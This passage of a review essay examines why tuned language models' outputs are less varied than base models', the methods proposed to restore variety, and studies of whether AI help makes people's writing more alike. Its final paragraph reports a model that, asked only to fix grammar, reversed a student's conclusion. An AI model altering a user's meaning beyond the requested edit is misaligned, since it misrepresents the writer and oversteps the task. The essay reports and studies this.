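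If the copy taught by the judge-tuned teacher were narrower than the copy taught by the untuned one, the difference would come from the judge's influence, passed on through SFT. If both were narrower than the copy trained on people's answers, the cause would be learning from one source instead of many. If all three were about equally narrow, and much narrower than the people who wrote the human answers, the most likely cause would be pre-training or SFT itself.

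The researchers would then train each copy further against a learned judge. As a control, they would repeat this training with the judge's scores shuffled at random among the answers to each prompt, which removes the influence of the judge's preferences but keeps the rest of the procedure. If most of the narrowing happens before the judge is used, real and shuffled scores should leave about the same variety. If the judge causes the narrowing, the copy trained on people's answers should narrow under real scores but stay varied under shuffled ones.

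The human-written answers would be the main expense at full scale, since Olmo 3's SFT stage uses more than two million examples. A smaller version looks feasible because Fortier and colleagues produced clear preferences with fewer than a thousand examples.

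## The view that what disappears is mostly error, not variety

The fourth explanation for why tuned models sound alike accepts that their output varies less, but denies that much of value is lost. A base model asked for a metaphor about time may write a good one, but it may also repeat the question, change the subject or stop making sense. Each of these failures raises the usual measures of variety. The argument has four steps:

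1. Base models' outputs differ partly because many of them fail, and there are many ways to fail.
2. Failed outputs are not worth keeping, so nothing is lost when tuning removes them.
3. A fair measure of variety therefore counts only acceptable outputs.
4. By that measure, tuned models lose little variety and may even gain some.

Few researchers dispute the first step. The others depend on how the counting works and on who decides what is acceptable.

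### Counting only acceptable outputs

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, propose a quality-adjusted measure that they call effective semantic diversity:

Effective semantic diversity = different acceptable outputs / all outputs

Suppose a base model and a tuned model each write ten metaphors about time. The base model's ten are all different, but seven are incoherent or off topic. The three usable ones compare time to a river, a thief and a pickpocket. The tuned model's ten are all usable and include five different comparisons: four are to a river, three to a weaver, and one each to a thief, a sculptor and a glacier.

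| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Different outputs | 10 | 5 |
| Different acceptable outputs | 3 | 5 |
| Effective semantic diversity | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Pairs of acceptable outputs that differ | 100% | 80% |

The tuned model produces more good ideas per attempt, but its good outputs repeat each other more. If tuning had only removed failures, the remaining answers would have kept their original proportions, as in Dymetman's filtered model.

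The result also depends on the number of attempts. If the tuned model can produce only five ideas, a hundred outputs will still contain only five. A base model that kept producing good new ideas at the same rate would reach thirty, though someone would have to pick them out from seventy failures.

### Programs and stories

Shypula and colleagues compared base versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 with versions from later training stages. Each model wrote 32 outputs for each of 108 programming prompts and 100 story prompts. The programming prompts described an input, such as a list of entries with four numbers each, but set no goal. Any program that ran on all the test inputs and returned something was acceptable, and two programs counted as the same if they returned the same results, so the test required no learned judge.

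On the programming prompts, preference-tuned models had higher effective semantic diversity than base models (by 1.29 standard deviations) and SFT models (by 0.77). Reinforcement learning accounted for most of the advantage over SFT, since the gain from DPO alone was not statistically significant. Among working programs only, those from preference-tuned models were 1.31 standard deviations less varied than those from SFT models. Preference tuning therefore narrowed the range of working programs, but the tuned models wrote so many more of them that the total number of different ones still rose.

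For stories, Shypula and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini, a language model, rate both the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair, on scales from 0 to 1. The distance between stories a and b was then:

Distance = quality(a) × quality(b) × (1 − similarity)

The table shows the scores for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and its Tülu 3 versions, multiplied by 100 and averaged over three prompt formats.

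| | Quality | Variety, ignoring quality | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 33 | 72 | 9.3 |
| SFT | 57 | 59 | 19.4 |
| DPO | 88 | 32 | 19.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 89 | 28 | 18.8 |

Shypula and colleagues report a large advantage for preference tuning over SFT on stories (1.54 standard deviations), but their raw scores don't show one. Across all four model families, average effective diversity rose from 9.1 for the base models to 16.9 after SFT and was still 16.9 after DPO, while the stories themselves became much more alike.

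The formula also reflects a choice about how much quality should count. It multiplies by the quality of both stories, so the rise in quality from 57 to 88 contributes a factor of about 2.4, enough to offset the loss of nearly half the variety. If quality counted only once, the SFT version would outscore the DPO version by roughly 34 to 28.

### Good answers that models rarely give

Some requests have many equally good answers, so errors cannot explain a model's failure to vary on them. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, report that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. They separate validity, the probability that an answer is acceptable, from diversity, the effective number of acceptable answers divided by the number that exist. If there are ten acceptable cities, and a model names one 91% of the time and each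 of the others 1% of the time, its validity is 1 and its diversity is 0.16.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues also examined whether models could drop bad continuations and keep good ones. They took a model's ranked list of possible next tokens, completed the text from each one, and had a language model judge the results. Good and bad options were mixed far down the list, so a cutoff that removes unlikely tokens removes good options along with the errors. These losses compound with each token chosen. If each of ten choices keeps 80% of the good continuations, only about 11% remain. The finding describes how models rank tokens and doesn't establish that tuning caused the problem.

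Nothing built into training protects the good options either. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* divides the goal of tuning into two parts, giving acceptable answers and varying them. It shows that when acceptable answers get a reward of 1 and all others get 0, standard reinforcement learning optimizes only the first part.

### Many views in one answer

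Even a fall in variety among good answers might do little harm if each answer contained more. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that tuned models combine in one answer what a base model would spread over several. They describe this as a shift from "distributional" pluralism, in which different answers give different views, to "Overton" pluralism, in which one answer presents the range of views.

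One study compared the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 with its chat version on 434 contested yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended ones. Each model answered every question five times. The study measured the similarity of two answers as the number of word stems they share, divided by the number that appear in either. GPT-4 rated helpfulness from 1 to 5.

| | Words per answer | Similarity | Helpfulness |
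|---|---|---|---|
| Contested questions, base | 37 | 0.17 | 2.21 |
| Contested questions, chat | 412 | 0.36 | 4.78 |
| Open-ended questions, base | 149 | 0.11 | 3.08 |
| Open-ended questions, chat | 552 | 0.34 | 4.94 |

On the contested questions, the base model mostly answered either yes or no, while the chat model presented both sides much more often. To look for useful content that the chat model had lost, Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether each chat answer covered everything in the corresponding base answers. When a base answer contained something the chat answer lacked, it tended to get a low rating for helpfulness.

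But answers also become alike in ways other than combining both sides. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the contested questions averaged only 98 words, but their similarity was 0.45, higher than Llama 2 Chat's. A reader of an answer that presents both sides also can't tell how often the base model took each one, even if it had answered yes nine times in ten.

Lake and colleagues also tried to get chat-style answers from the base model without tuning it. They put example questions and answers in the prompt, along with a summary of the chat model's answer. On the open-ended questions, the closest of five base answers had a similarity of 0.33 to the chat answer, about the same as the average similarity between two chat answers (0.34). They conclude that tuning selects from what the base model could already write. But the summary contained much of the chat answer's content, and choosing the closest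 of five made a match easier.

The combined answer preserves positions better than style. Five people asked whether there is a gender pay gap might give a joke, a personal story, a table of figures, an angry paragraph and a one-word reply. A tuned model can report all their views in one even-tempered essay, but only in a single voice. Lake and colleagues compared sets of word stems and ratings of content, and neither was designed to measure a loss of voice. Fiction is even harder to combine, because listing five possible endings in one story would not produce five stories.

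### The variety that a task calls for

Whether sameness is a fault depends on the request. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin et al., 2025) divides requests into eight types and specifies the variety a user would want from each.

| Type of request | Example | Variety wanted |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | None |
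| Several correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | Different correct answers |
| Random choice | A roll of a die | Different outcomes |
| Problem with one solution | The number of divisors of 196 | Different methods |
| Open design problem | A comfortable room that uses little energy | Different solutions |
| Encyclopedia question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | Different factual perspectives |
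| Creative writing | A riddle | Different creative elements |
| Advice or opinion | A Mother's Day gift | Different views |

The first row supports the view that some variety is error. Jain and colleagues asked models questions with one correct answer. When they raised the temperature or asked for "different" answers, the models gave about two different answers in five attempts, so at least one was wrong.

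Twenty-two people judged whether pairs of GPT-4o answers differed meaningfully. Half saw a definition of meaningful difference suited to the type of request and half did not, but the two groups' majority verdicts largely agreed (correlation 0.90). Individual raters agreed least about creative writing, where 74% of their judgments matched, compared with 99% for questions with one correct answer. These figures are rough because there were only 15 pairs per type, but they suggest that meaningful variety is hardest to define in creative writing.

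Jain and colleagues also argue that the apparent conflict between quality and variety comes partly from poor measures. When they measured variety by vocabulary and quality by a reward model, methods that made GPT-4o's answers more varied also lowered their quality scores considerably. When language models judged variety by the definitions above and quality by a checklist for each prompt, the loss in quality was negligible. But the prompts that produced the most varied answers told the model to vary the same features the judges looked for, which favored those prompts. The experiment also compared ways of prompting finished models, so it does not measure what tuning removed.

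### Too much variety

If some variety is error, a model can have too much variety. The September 2026 study by Skobelev, Fithian and Han uses human answers as the target instead of a quality filter. A model is over-dispersed if its answers match each other less often than people's do, and its diversity is calibrated if they match equally often. On programming problems, two Gemma models gave less varied answers than the human programmers, and two Qwen models gave more varied ones.

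Some of the Qwen models' extra variety may have been mistakes, because their programs only had to parse as Python, while the human programs had all passed the problem's tests. Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned all four models on the accepted human programs, and each moved closer to the human level of variety, whether it had started above or below it. On survey questions, all four came within 10% of the human level after about 3,000 examples. Training on fewer examples could move a model further from the human level. One Qwen model started near that level on a large American survey, but early in fine-tuning it had fewer than half as many effective choices as the people did.

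Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the model's matching rate and the human rate can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. Suppose two people give the same answer 25% of the time, as they would if they chose among four equally common answers. If the divergence is 0.01, the model's rate must be between 15% and 35%, which is equivalent to between 6.7 and 2.9 equally common answers. A model that imitates people closely enough must therefore vary about as much as they do. The proof doesn't give this guarantee for a model tuned against a learned judge, because it only covers imitation.

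### When the filter is itself a learned judge

Outside programming, the evidence for this view relies heavily on language models as judges. Shypula and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to judge which stories were good, and Lake and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge which answers were helpful. If these models favor the same kind of text that tuning rewards, they will rate unusual but good text as a failure. The finding that tuning removed mostly failures would then be partly circular.

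Suppose human readers would have accepted two of the seven metaphors that the judge rejected in the earlier example. The base model would then have five different acceptable outputs, as many as the tuned model, and its apparent disadvantage would disappear.

Reward models' lower scores for text converted into African American Language, and the metrics' disagreement with readers over translated novels, make such mistakes plausible.

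The objection doesn't show how many good outputs the judges reject, and many base-model outputs are plainly useless. Lake and colleagues cite a base model that answered a question with a block of data code. They also checked a small number of GPT-4's ratings and generally agreed with its rankings. A more direct test would have people read a judge's rejected outputs, without knowing which model wrote them, and count those worth keeping.

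### Where the view holds

The view is strongest where a program can check the answer, because the check doesn't favor any style. Even there, removing errors explains only part of the lost variety. Karouzos and colleagues found that it accounted for nearly all of the loss on one set of programming tasks but little of it on formatting instructions.

The view is weaker for fiction and personal voice. Removing erratic writing may explain much of the stylistic variety lost in the study of story endings, but it probably doesn't explain why the tuned model ended up well below published writers in variety. For dialect, the filter may itself create the problem, because a judge that marks down nonstandard grammar would count the loss of a dialect as an improvement in quality.

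## Whether variety can be restored without losing quality

Researchers have tried many ways to make tuned models' output more varied. Their results help test the four explanations, because each predicts a different outcome. If the objective narrows output, a new objective should restore variety even with the same judge. If the judge's preferences are at fault, restoring variety should require a judge with different preferences. If pre-training or supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did the damage, changing later stages should restore little variety. If most of the lost variety was error, restoring it should lower quality.

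### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues designed Verbalized Sampling as a remedy for typicality bias, but it changes only the prompt:

1. The prompt asks for five answers instead of one, each with a probability.
2. It tells the model to draw them at random from the full range of possible answers, or only from unlikely ones (for example, those with a probability below 0.10).
3. The user keeps all five or picks one, either at random or according to the stated probabilities.

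The reasoning is that a tuned model gives the most typical response to any request. If the request is for a coffee joke, that response is one particular joke, but if the request is for a distribution of coffee jokes, it is a range that should resemble the one the model learned in pre-training.

The method raised the semantic diversity of poems, stories and jokes to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its level under ordinary prompting. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

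| | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a plain list produced nearly all of the gain for jokes but almost none for stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no clear benefit from asking for probabilities on simple questions with many correct answers. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers, it covered 93% of the possible ones with a plain list request and 87% with a request that included probabilities. These figures were 76% and 78% when the instructions were in the system prompt, so the placement of the instructions mattered more than whether they asked for probabilities.

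Zhang and colleagues also compared the diversity of poems written by the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 at different training stages. The base model scored 45.4%. With ordinary prompting, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed at about 30% throughout, and after DPO the model kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity, compared with 23.8% under ordinary prompting. DPO seems to have suppressed answers without erasing them, since a different prompt could still elicit them. Verbalized Sampling did not recover all the diversity lost at SFT, though some of the base model's variety may have come from bad poems.

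A model that writes a list has its earlier answers in context and can avoid repeating them, so the result doesn't show that any single answer has become less predictable.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded the quality of the creative writing, while the human raters judged only its variety. By Claude's grades, the basic method lowered quality somewhat, especially in smaller models. Versions that added reasoning or further rounds of requests raised quality in larger models.

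Another experiment tested whether the added variety was useful without relying on a grader's taste. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 mathematics problems with each prompting method, then fine-tuned smaller models on the problems. The smaller models' average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 30.6% with problems requested one at a time, 34.3% with plain lists and 36.1% with Verbalized Sampling, so the added variety was not just error.

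### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single reply, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

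Error here is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Always answering A when the target is 70–30 gives an error of 0.3. Over five tasks, eight ways of asking for one answer at a time had average errors of 0.43 to 0.52. Two ways of asking for a description had errors of 0.03.

Describing a distribution of answers is easy when the prompt states the percentages. In a harder test, GPT-4o had to estimate how the public answered 100 questions from American opinion surveys. Its average error was 0.22 when it described the distribution and 0.46 when it answered as 100 simulated respondents, one at a time. *CogGym* (2026) reports a similar gap for Gemini 3.1 Pro on text-based psychology experiments. The median divergence from people's answers was 0.11 for descriptions and 0.29 for ten separate answers, though even a perfect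 sampler would not match people's answers exactly with only ten.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) used the same approach for flights from Indianapolis. One request to Llama 3.3 70B produced 34 or 35 destinations with probabilities, while repeated requests for a single destination produced almost no variation.

Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem. In some of the tests by Jang and colleagues, the leading answer was more than a million times as likely as the runner-up. Getting a 70–30 split from those odds would take a temperature of about 17, but the highest available was 2.

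Jang and colleagues also measured the error at each stage of an older Olmo model's training. It rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. SFT and DPO each account for about two fifths of the increase. The error also rose from 0.20 to 0.45 in a Mistral model whose public description mentions SFT but not reinforcement learning from human feedback.

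The word "cannot" in their title is too strong. Sakana AI's *String Seed of Thought* has the model write a random string and work out its answer from that string. With reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, the results came close to true random sampling. On NoveltyBench, the method beat the other approaches in all six categories. Jang and colleagues had found that step-by-step sampling failed in GPT-4o because its "random" numbers were predictable. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. A long string may work better because small variations in many characters add up.

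### Whether models can still be steered

Prompting can restore variety only if the model changes its answers to fit the examples or instructions in the prompt, an ability called in-context steerability. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on tasks such as predicting a person's survey answers from their earlier ones. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy on these tasks in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On tests of general ability, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2.

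Their remedy is supervised fine-tuning without a quality judge. Each training example is a description followed by many answers from the same source, such as one person's opinions, in random order. The model learns to predict each answer from the description and the answers before it. Because any of the answers could come first, the model's error on the first answer is lowest on average when it gives each possible answer the same probability as the source does.

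On new multiple-choice tasks, the resulting models matched the base models' accuracy in 10 of 15 comparisons, beat it in 3 and fell short in 2. Supervised fine-tuning therefore doesn't have to reduce steerability. This is evidence that the choice of fine-tuning data matters and that imitation doesn't always narrow a model.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favor one side of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism. This made the models harder to steer toward the other side, even on new topics. It happened with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, and a weaker KL penalty made the problem worse in the last two. In most failures, the model could no longer identify which answer matched the view it had been asked to take. Training it only to recognize the matching answer restored much of its steerability. Ordinary post-training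 is much less one-sided than this experiment.

Dierking and colleagues also propose stance-distribution matching. Developers set how often each view should appear, and training maximizes the reward while keeping the model close to those shares. A language model identifies the view in each answer. In theory, answers within each view keep the same relative frequencies as under ordinary reward optimization. The method could therefore balance yes and no answers to a contested question while every "yes" still made the same argument.

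### Putting back part of the base model

Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, replaced some layers of a tuned model with the same layers from its base model. To choose the layers, they prompted the models for random digits or letters within a range, because a program can measure both the validity and the variety of the answers. They picked the combination of layers that gave the most varied answers while keeping at least 90% of the tuned model's validity. They restored 6 layers in Llama, 11 in Gemma and 16 in Qwen.

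The mixed models gave more varied stories, open-ended answers and mathematical solutions, with little reported loss of quality. On the digit and letter tasks, some combinations beat the fully tuned model on validity or variety without doing worse on the other. Following instructions therefore didn't require losing all of that variety. But because the method mixes the base model's weights back in, it doesn't show that the tuned model had retained the missing answers. It also doesn't separate the effects of SFT from those of a judge, since both were applied between the base and tuned versions.

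*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* combines the base and instruction-tuned versions differently. It trains the base model further on creative writing, then restores its ability to follow instructions by adding a fraction of the weight changes from instruction tuning. Using only a fraction might limit sampling error, which rose steadily when Jang and colleagues added increasing amounts of those changes to a base model.

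In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) teach a tuned model to insert a marker that switches it to freer writing, closer to a base model's. Annotators rated this model's stories more creative than the ordinary tuned model's in 70.3% of cases. Reinforcement learning on mathematics also worked better when it started from this model, by about five percentage points on one test.

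### Changing the reward

Two methods address the mathematical argument directly. The first, from *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, is called MARA (mode anchored reward augmentation). It picks one good answer z that the reference model often gives and uses it as an anchor. Every other good answer y then gets this reward:

New reward for y = r(z) + β ln(q(z) / q(y))

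Here q is the reference model's probability. Suppose the river and the pickpocket both score 1, the reference model splits 80–20 between them, and β is 0.1. The river is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. The pickpocket's reward rises to 1 + 0.1 × ln 4, or about 1.14. In the penalized optimum, this increase multiplies the pickpocket's odds relative to the river by four, making the two equally likely.

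The second is inverse probability scaling. Sinha and colleagues divide each answer's reward by that answer's share of the current group of attempts. Suppose every answer has a reward of 1, and eight of ten attempts use the river while two use the pickpocket. The scaled reward is 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 for each river and 1 / 0.2 = 5 for each pickpocket. Training then favors the pickpocket until the shares are equal and both scaled rewards are 2. If the original rewards differ, the shares settle in proportion to them.

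| Share of river and pickpocket | Both score 1 | River 1.0, pickpocket 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward with KL penalty | 80–20 | 92–8 |
| MARA, if both count as good | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| Inverse probability scaling, no KL penalty | 50–50 | 53–47 |

Both methods are harder to apply to prose. MARA equalizes the probabilities of texts, not ideas, so an idea with a thousand good wordings would still appear more often than an idea with ten. Inverse probability scaling needs a rule for deciding when two answers count as the same. If every story in a group counts as different, each has the same share, so the scaling changes nothing.

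Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing tasks whose outcomes are easy to compare, such as designing molecules. Their method cut the distance from the target distribution by 89% on a two-dimensional grid but by only 29% on a four-dimensional one. The MARA experiments included language tasks without verifiable answers, and reportedly increased diversity there without reducing quality. These results support the view that the objective narrows output, most clearly in tasks where a program can count the solutions.

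### Choosing rarer winners

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes which answers DPO learns from. Its method, DivPO, samples many answers to a prompt and scores them with a reward model. It then pairs the most unusual answer from a group near the top score with the most common answer from a group near the bottom, whereas ordinary DPO would pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one.

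In one experiment, a model had to give a random person's first name, birthplace and job in a fixed format. The reward depended only on whether the format was valid, not on a judge's preferences. The table shows the versions that trained on fresh answers at each step.

| | Valid outputs | Different values per 100 valid outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 46% | 24.1 |
| After DPO | 100% | 8.5 |
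| After DivPO | 99.8% | 54.1 |

Like a type-token ratio, this rate falls as outputs accumulate, so the first row looks better than it should. But DPO also reduced the absolute number of different values per category, from about 1,100 to about 850, while doubling the number of valid outputs. Optimization can therefore narrow output without a biased judge. Lanchantin and colleagues describe DivPO's advantage over DPO as 45.6%, but that is the difference in percentage points. The relative increase is more than sixfold.

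Their other headline figure, a 74.6% gain in "story diversity" over DPO, comes from lists of five story keywords. When Llama turned the keywords into paragraph-long stories, the number of different words rose by 15%. The keyword lists scored 6.4% lower for quality and the stories about 2% lower. Both quality scores came from ArmoRM, the reward model that had also helped select the keyword training pairs.

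In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) chose winners in the usual way but gave unusual winners more weight in training. They paired Reddit stories written for the same prompt and used readers' votes to decide each winner. A pair's weight depends on how far the winner is, in meaning and style, from the other stories for that prompt. If three of four stories are nearly identical, they get a weight of 0 and the fourth gets 4. This explains why quality fell when each prompt had only four stories, and setting a minimum weight largely fixed the problem.

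With the full data, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model came close to the human stories in semantic diversity and scored slightly below them in stylistic diversity. Five of the researchers then compared sets of four stories without knowing which model had written them.

| Weighted DPO compared with | Better best story | More varied set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68% to 24% | 100% to 0% |
| Ordinary DPO on the same stories | 50% to 34% | 62% to 26% |

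The quality difference from ordinary DPO could be due to chance, and the evaluators barely agreed on which of those two models was more varied. They also read summaries, so they could not judge style. Even ordinary DPO on the Reddit stories gave more varied output than GPT-4o, and Chung and colleagues suggest this was because the human stories were varied. This fits the view that the source of the training text matters a great deal.

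### Rewarding difference and quality together

The most informative comparison is in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Its method, DARLING, uses a classifier to decide which of a model's answers to a prompt are equivalent, and then multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differ from it. Suppose two of four answers are equivalent and the other two are unique. Each of the equivalent answers differs from two of the other three, so a score of 0.9 is reduced to 0.6. A unique answer that scores 0.7 keeps its full score and therefore ranks higher.

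The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Distinct answers are counted out of ten on NoveltyBench, and the win rate is based on GPT-4o's judgments on a standard set of prompts.

| | Distinct answers | Distinct four-word runs | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.28 | 93.9% | 31.9% |
| GRPO, quality only | 2.08 | 92.8% | 48.7% |
| GRPO with extra reward for unlikely answers | 3.53 | 93.2% | 45.6% |
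| DARLING | 5.49 | 96.0% | 55.2% |

Training on quality alone removed about 60% of the distinct answers while hardly changing the wording measure, so the model lost more variety in its ideas than in its wording. It had already been through post-training, which means optimizing against a learned judge can cause a large further loss. DARLING used the same reward model and avoided the loss, so the reward model's preferences can't be the whole explanation. Scoring each answer on its own seems to be a large part of the problem. As with the naturalness reward in translation, adding a second reward preserved a quality that the first reward didn't measure.

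DARLING's classifier learned from the same human labels as NoveltyBench's, so DARLING partly trained models for the benchmark used to test them. The quality scores are also somewhat doubtful. One prompt asked for the name of one shop that sells leather wallets, with no reasoning. The 70-billion-parameter Llama's four answers were all "Amazon". After DARLING training, its answers were Fossil, Coach and Bellroy (twice), but each included several lines of reasons despite the instruction.

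A 2026 successor by Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, scores a whole set of answers with a determinant, a number calculated from the table of their similarities. For two answers with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², so the score falls from 0.84 at a similarity of 0.4 to 0.36 at 0.8 and 0 for identical answers. *Creative Preference Optimization* instead changes the judge's training data, using more than 200,000 human responses and ratings from psychological tests of creativity. Its models beat GPT-4o in both automatic and human evaluations, which suggests that training a judge to reward originality can also help.

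### Who judged quality, and what became more varied

| Method | Judge of quality | What became more varied |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized Sampling | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Mainly ideas |
| DivPO | ArmoRM | Names, places, jobs and wording |
| Deviation-weighted DPO | Reward model trained on Reddit votes; five of the researchers | Ideas and style |
| DARLING | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Mainly ideas |

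Of these four sets of experiments, only the one by Chung and colleagues included human comparisons of writing quality, and the researchers made those comparisons themselves. The claim that variety returned without a loss of quality therefore rests mostly on scores from learned judges. If those judges score unusual writing too low, quality could have fallen less than reported, or even risen. If they give higher scores for length or polish, their scores could hide a real decline.

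Restoring variety in the features that researchers measure can also leave other features uniform. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that story openings and emotional arcs still lost variety under training methods designed to preserve diversity. The paper tentatively attributes this to training that exploits and amplifies preferences hidden in the reward, which fits the view that the judges' preferences narrow output. Rewarding different plots does not train a model to vary its openings if the judge always scores one kind of opening highest.

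## Whether people's own writing becomes more alike

Language models could make people's writing more alike if people pass on text that a model wrote, have a model edit their own text, or pick up a model's habits and use them when they write without it.

Studies often don't separate text written by a model from text people write with a model's help. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) discusses AI-assisted work but includes an experiment by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which human essays added two to eight times as much to a collection's variety as GPT-4's essays. The experiment didn't compare people who had AI help with people who didn't. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) notes that most of the studies it reviews have the same limitation.

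Most of this research also tests how using a finished model affects people's writing, not how training the model against a learned judge does. It can show that using the model makes people's texts more alike, but not which part of the model's training causes this.

### Co-writing with a base model and a tuned one

One experiment comes closer to testing the judge's role. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, hired 38 writers to produce 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics. In each session, a writer produced one essay alone, one with the base model GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. When the writer pressed a key, the model suggested five ways to continue. Writers accepted one about 70% of the time with either model, and each model wrote about a third of the text in the essays it was used for.

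Another language model summarized every essay as a list of key points. Padmakumar and He then measured how much the wording of these lists overlapped between essays on the same topic, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between essays' key points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Distinct key points | 79% | 78% | 74% |
| Distinct five-word runs | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

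Only InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike, and the effect was small, with overlap rising by 8%. The significance test for overlap may overstate the certainty of this result because it treats the essays' scores as independent, although each score comes from comparing one essay with the others. The number of distinct key points also fell significantly, based on a different test.

The similarity came from the model's text. InstructGPT's five suggestions resembled each other more than GPT-3's did (0.20 against 0.11), and the key points it contributed were also more alike. The text people typed themselves was no more repetitive than essays written without a model.

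This is the best evidence that tuning affects the variety of people's work, but it doesn't isolate the judge's effect. InstructGPT was trained with both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning, and no one wrote with a version trained only with SFT. In Olmo 3, SFT alone removed much of the variety, so it could explain some or all of the difference here. Researchers could test this by having people write with copies of Olmo 3 from each training stage. Trott, in *Language models and language change*, adds that both models are now outdated and that choosing from a menu of continuations is unlike the way most people use chatbots.

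### Better stories that resemble each other

A model can also make people's work more alike by supplying only the idea. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write eight-sentence stories for young readers. One group wrote without help, another could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had been offered help.

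Access to five ideas raised stories' novelty ratings by 8.1% and their usefulness ratings, which included how publishable they seemed, by 9.0%. Writers who scored low on a creativity test gained the most, and those who scored highest gained little.

The stories also became more similar. Doshi and Hauser compared each story's embedding with the average of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Similarity rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with up to five. Scores for the unaided stories spanned 8.1 points, so these increases equal 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. The range is a rough basis for comparison because it depends on the most extreme stories.

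de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 effects from 19 studies that compared people working with generative AI and people working alone. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the average effect as d = 0.334, or a third of a standard deviation. If similarity scores follow a normal curve, a random AI-assisted work would be closer to the rest of its group than a random unassisted one about 59% of the time, where no effect would give 50%. Publication bias didn't explain the result.

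The effect was stronger when people worked on a defined problem, such as improving public transport, than when they did an open-ended exercise, such as listing uses for a paperclip. Because the average covers ideas, designs and stories, it doesn't show how much people's vocabulary or style converged.

### Text that a model writes or edits

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They assigned 45 to write without a language model and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. About half of the 55 used it for little or none of the text, and their essays resembled those of the control group. The rest had it generate much more of the text.

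The share of essays that took a neutral position was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than in the control group. This is a relative increase, like a rise from 20% to 34%. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them.

Access to the model was randomly assigned, but people chose how heavily to use it. Those without a firm opinion may have relied on it more, and might have written neutral essays without it. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem. The experiment also used only one question, and a language model classified the essays' positions.

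Abdulhai and colleagues also studied editing, using 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had revised a draft after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. The students' revisions changed the meaning slightly and in various directions, while the models' revisions changed it more and in a common direction. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 31% to 56% fewer pronouns and 40% to 87% more adjectives.

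In one draft, a student concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because their benefits did not outweigh their drawbacks. Claude Haiku, asked only to fix the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

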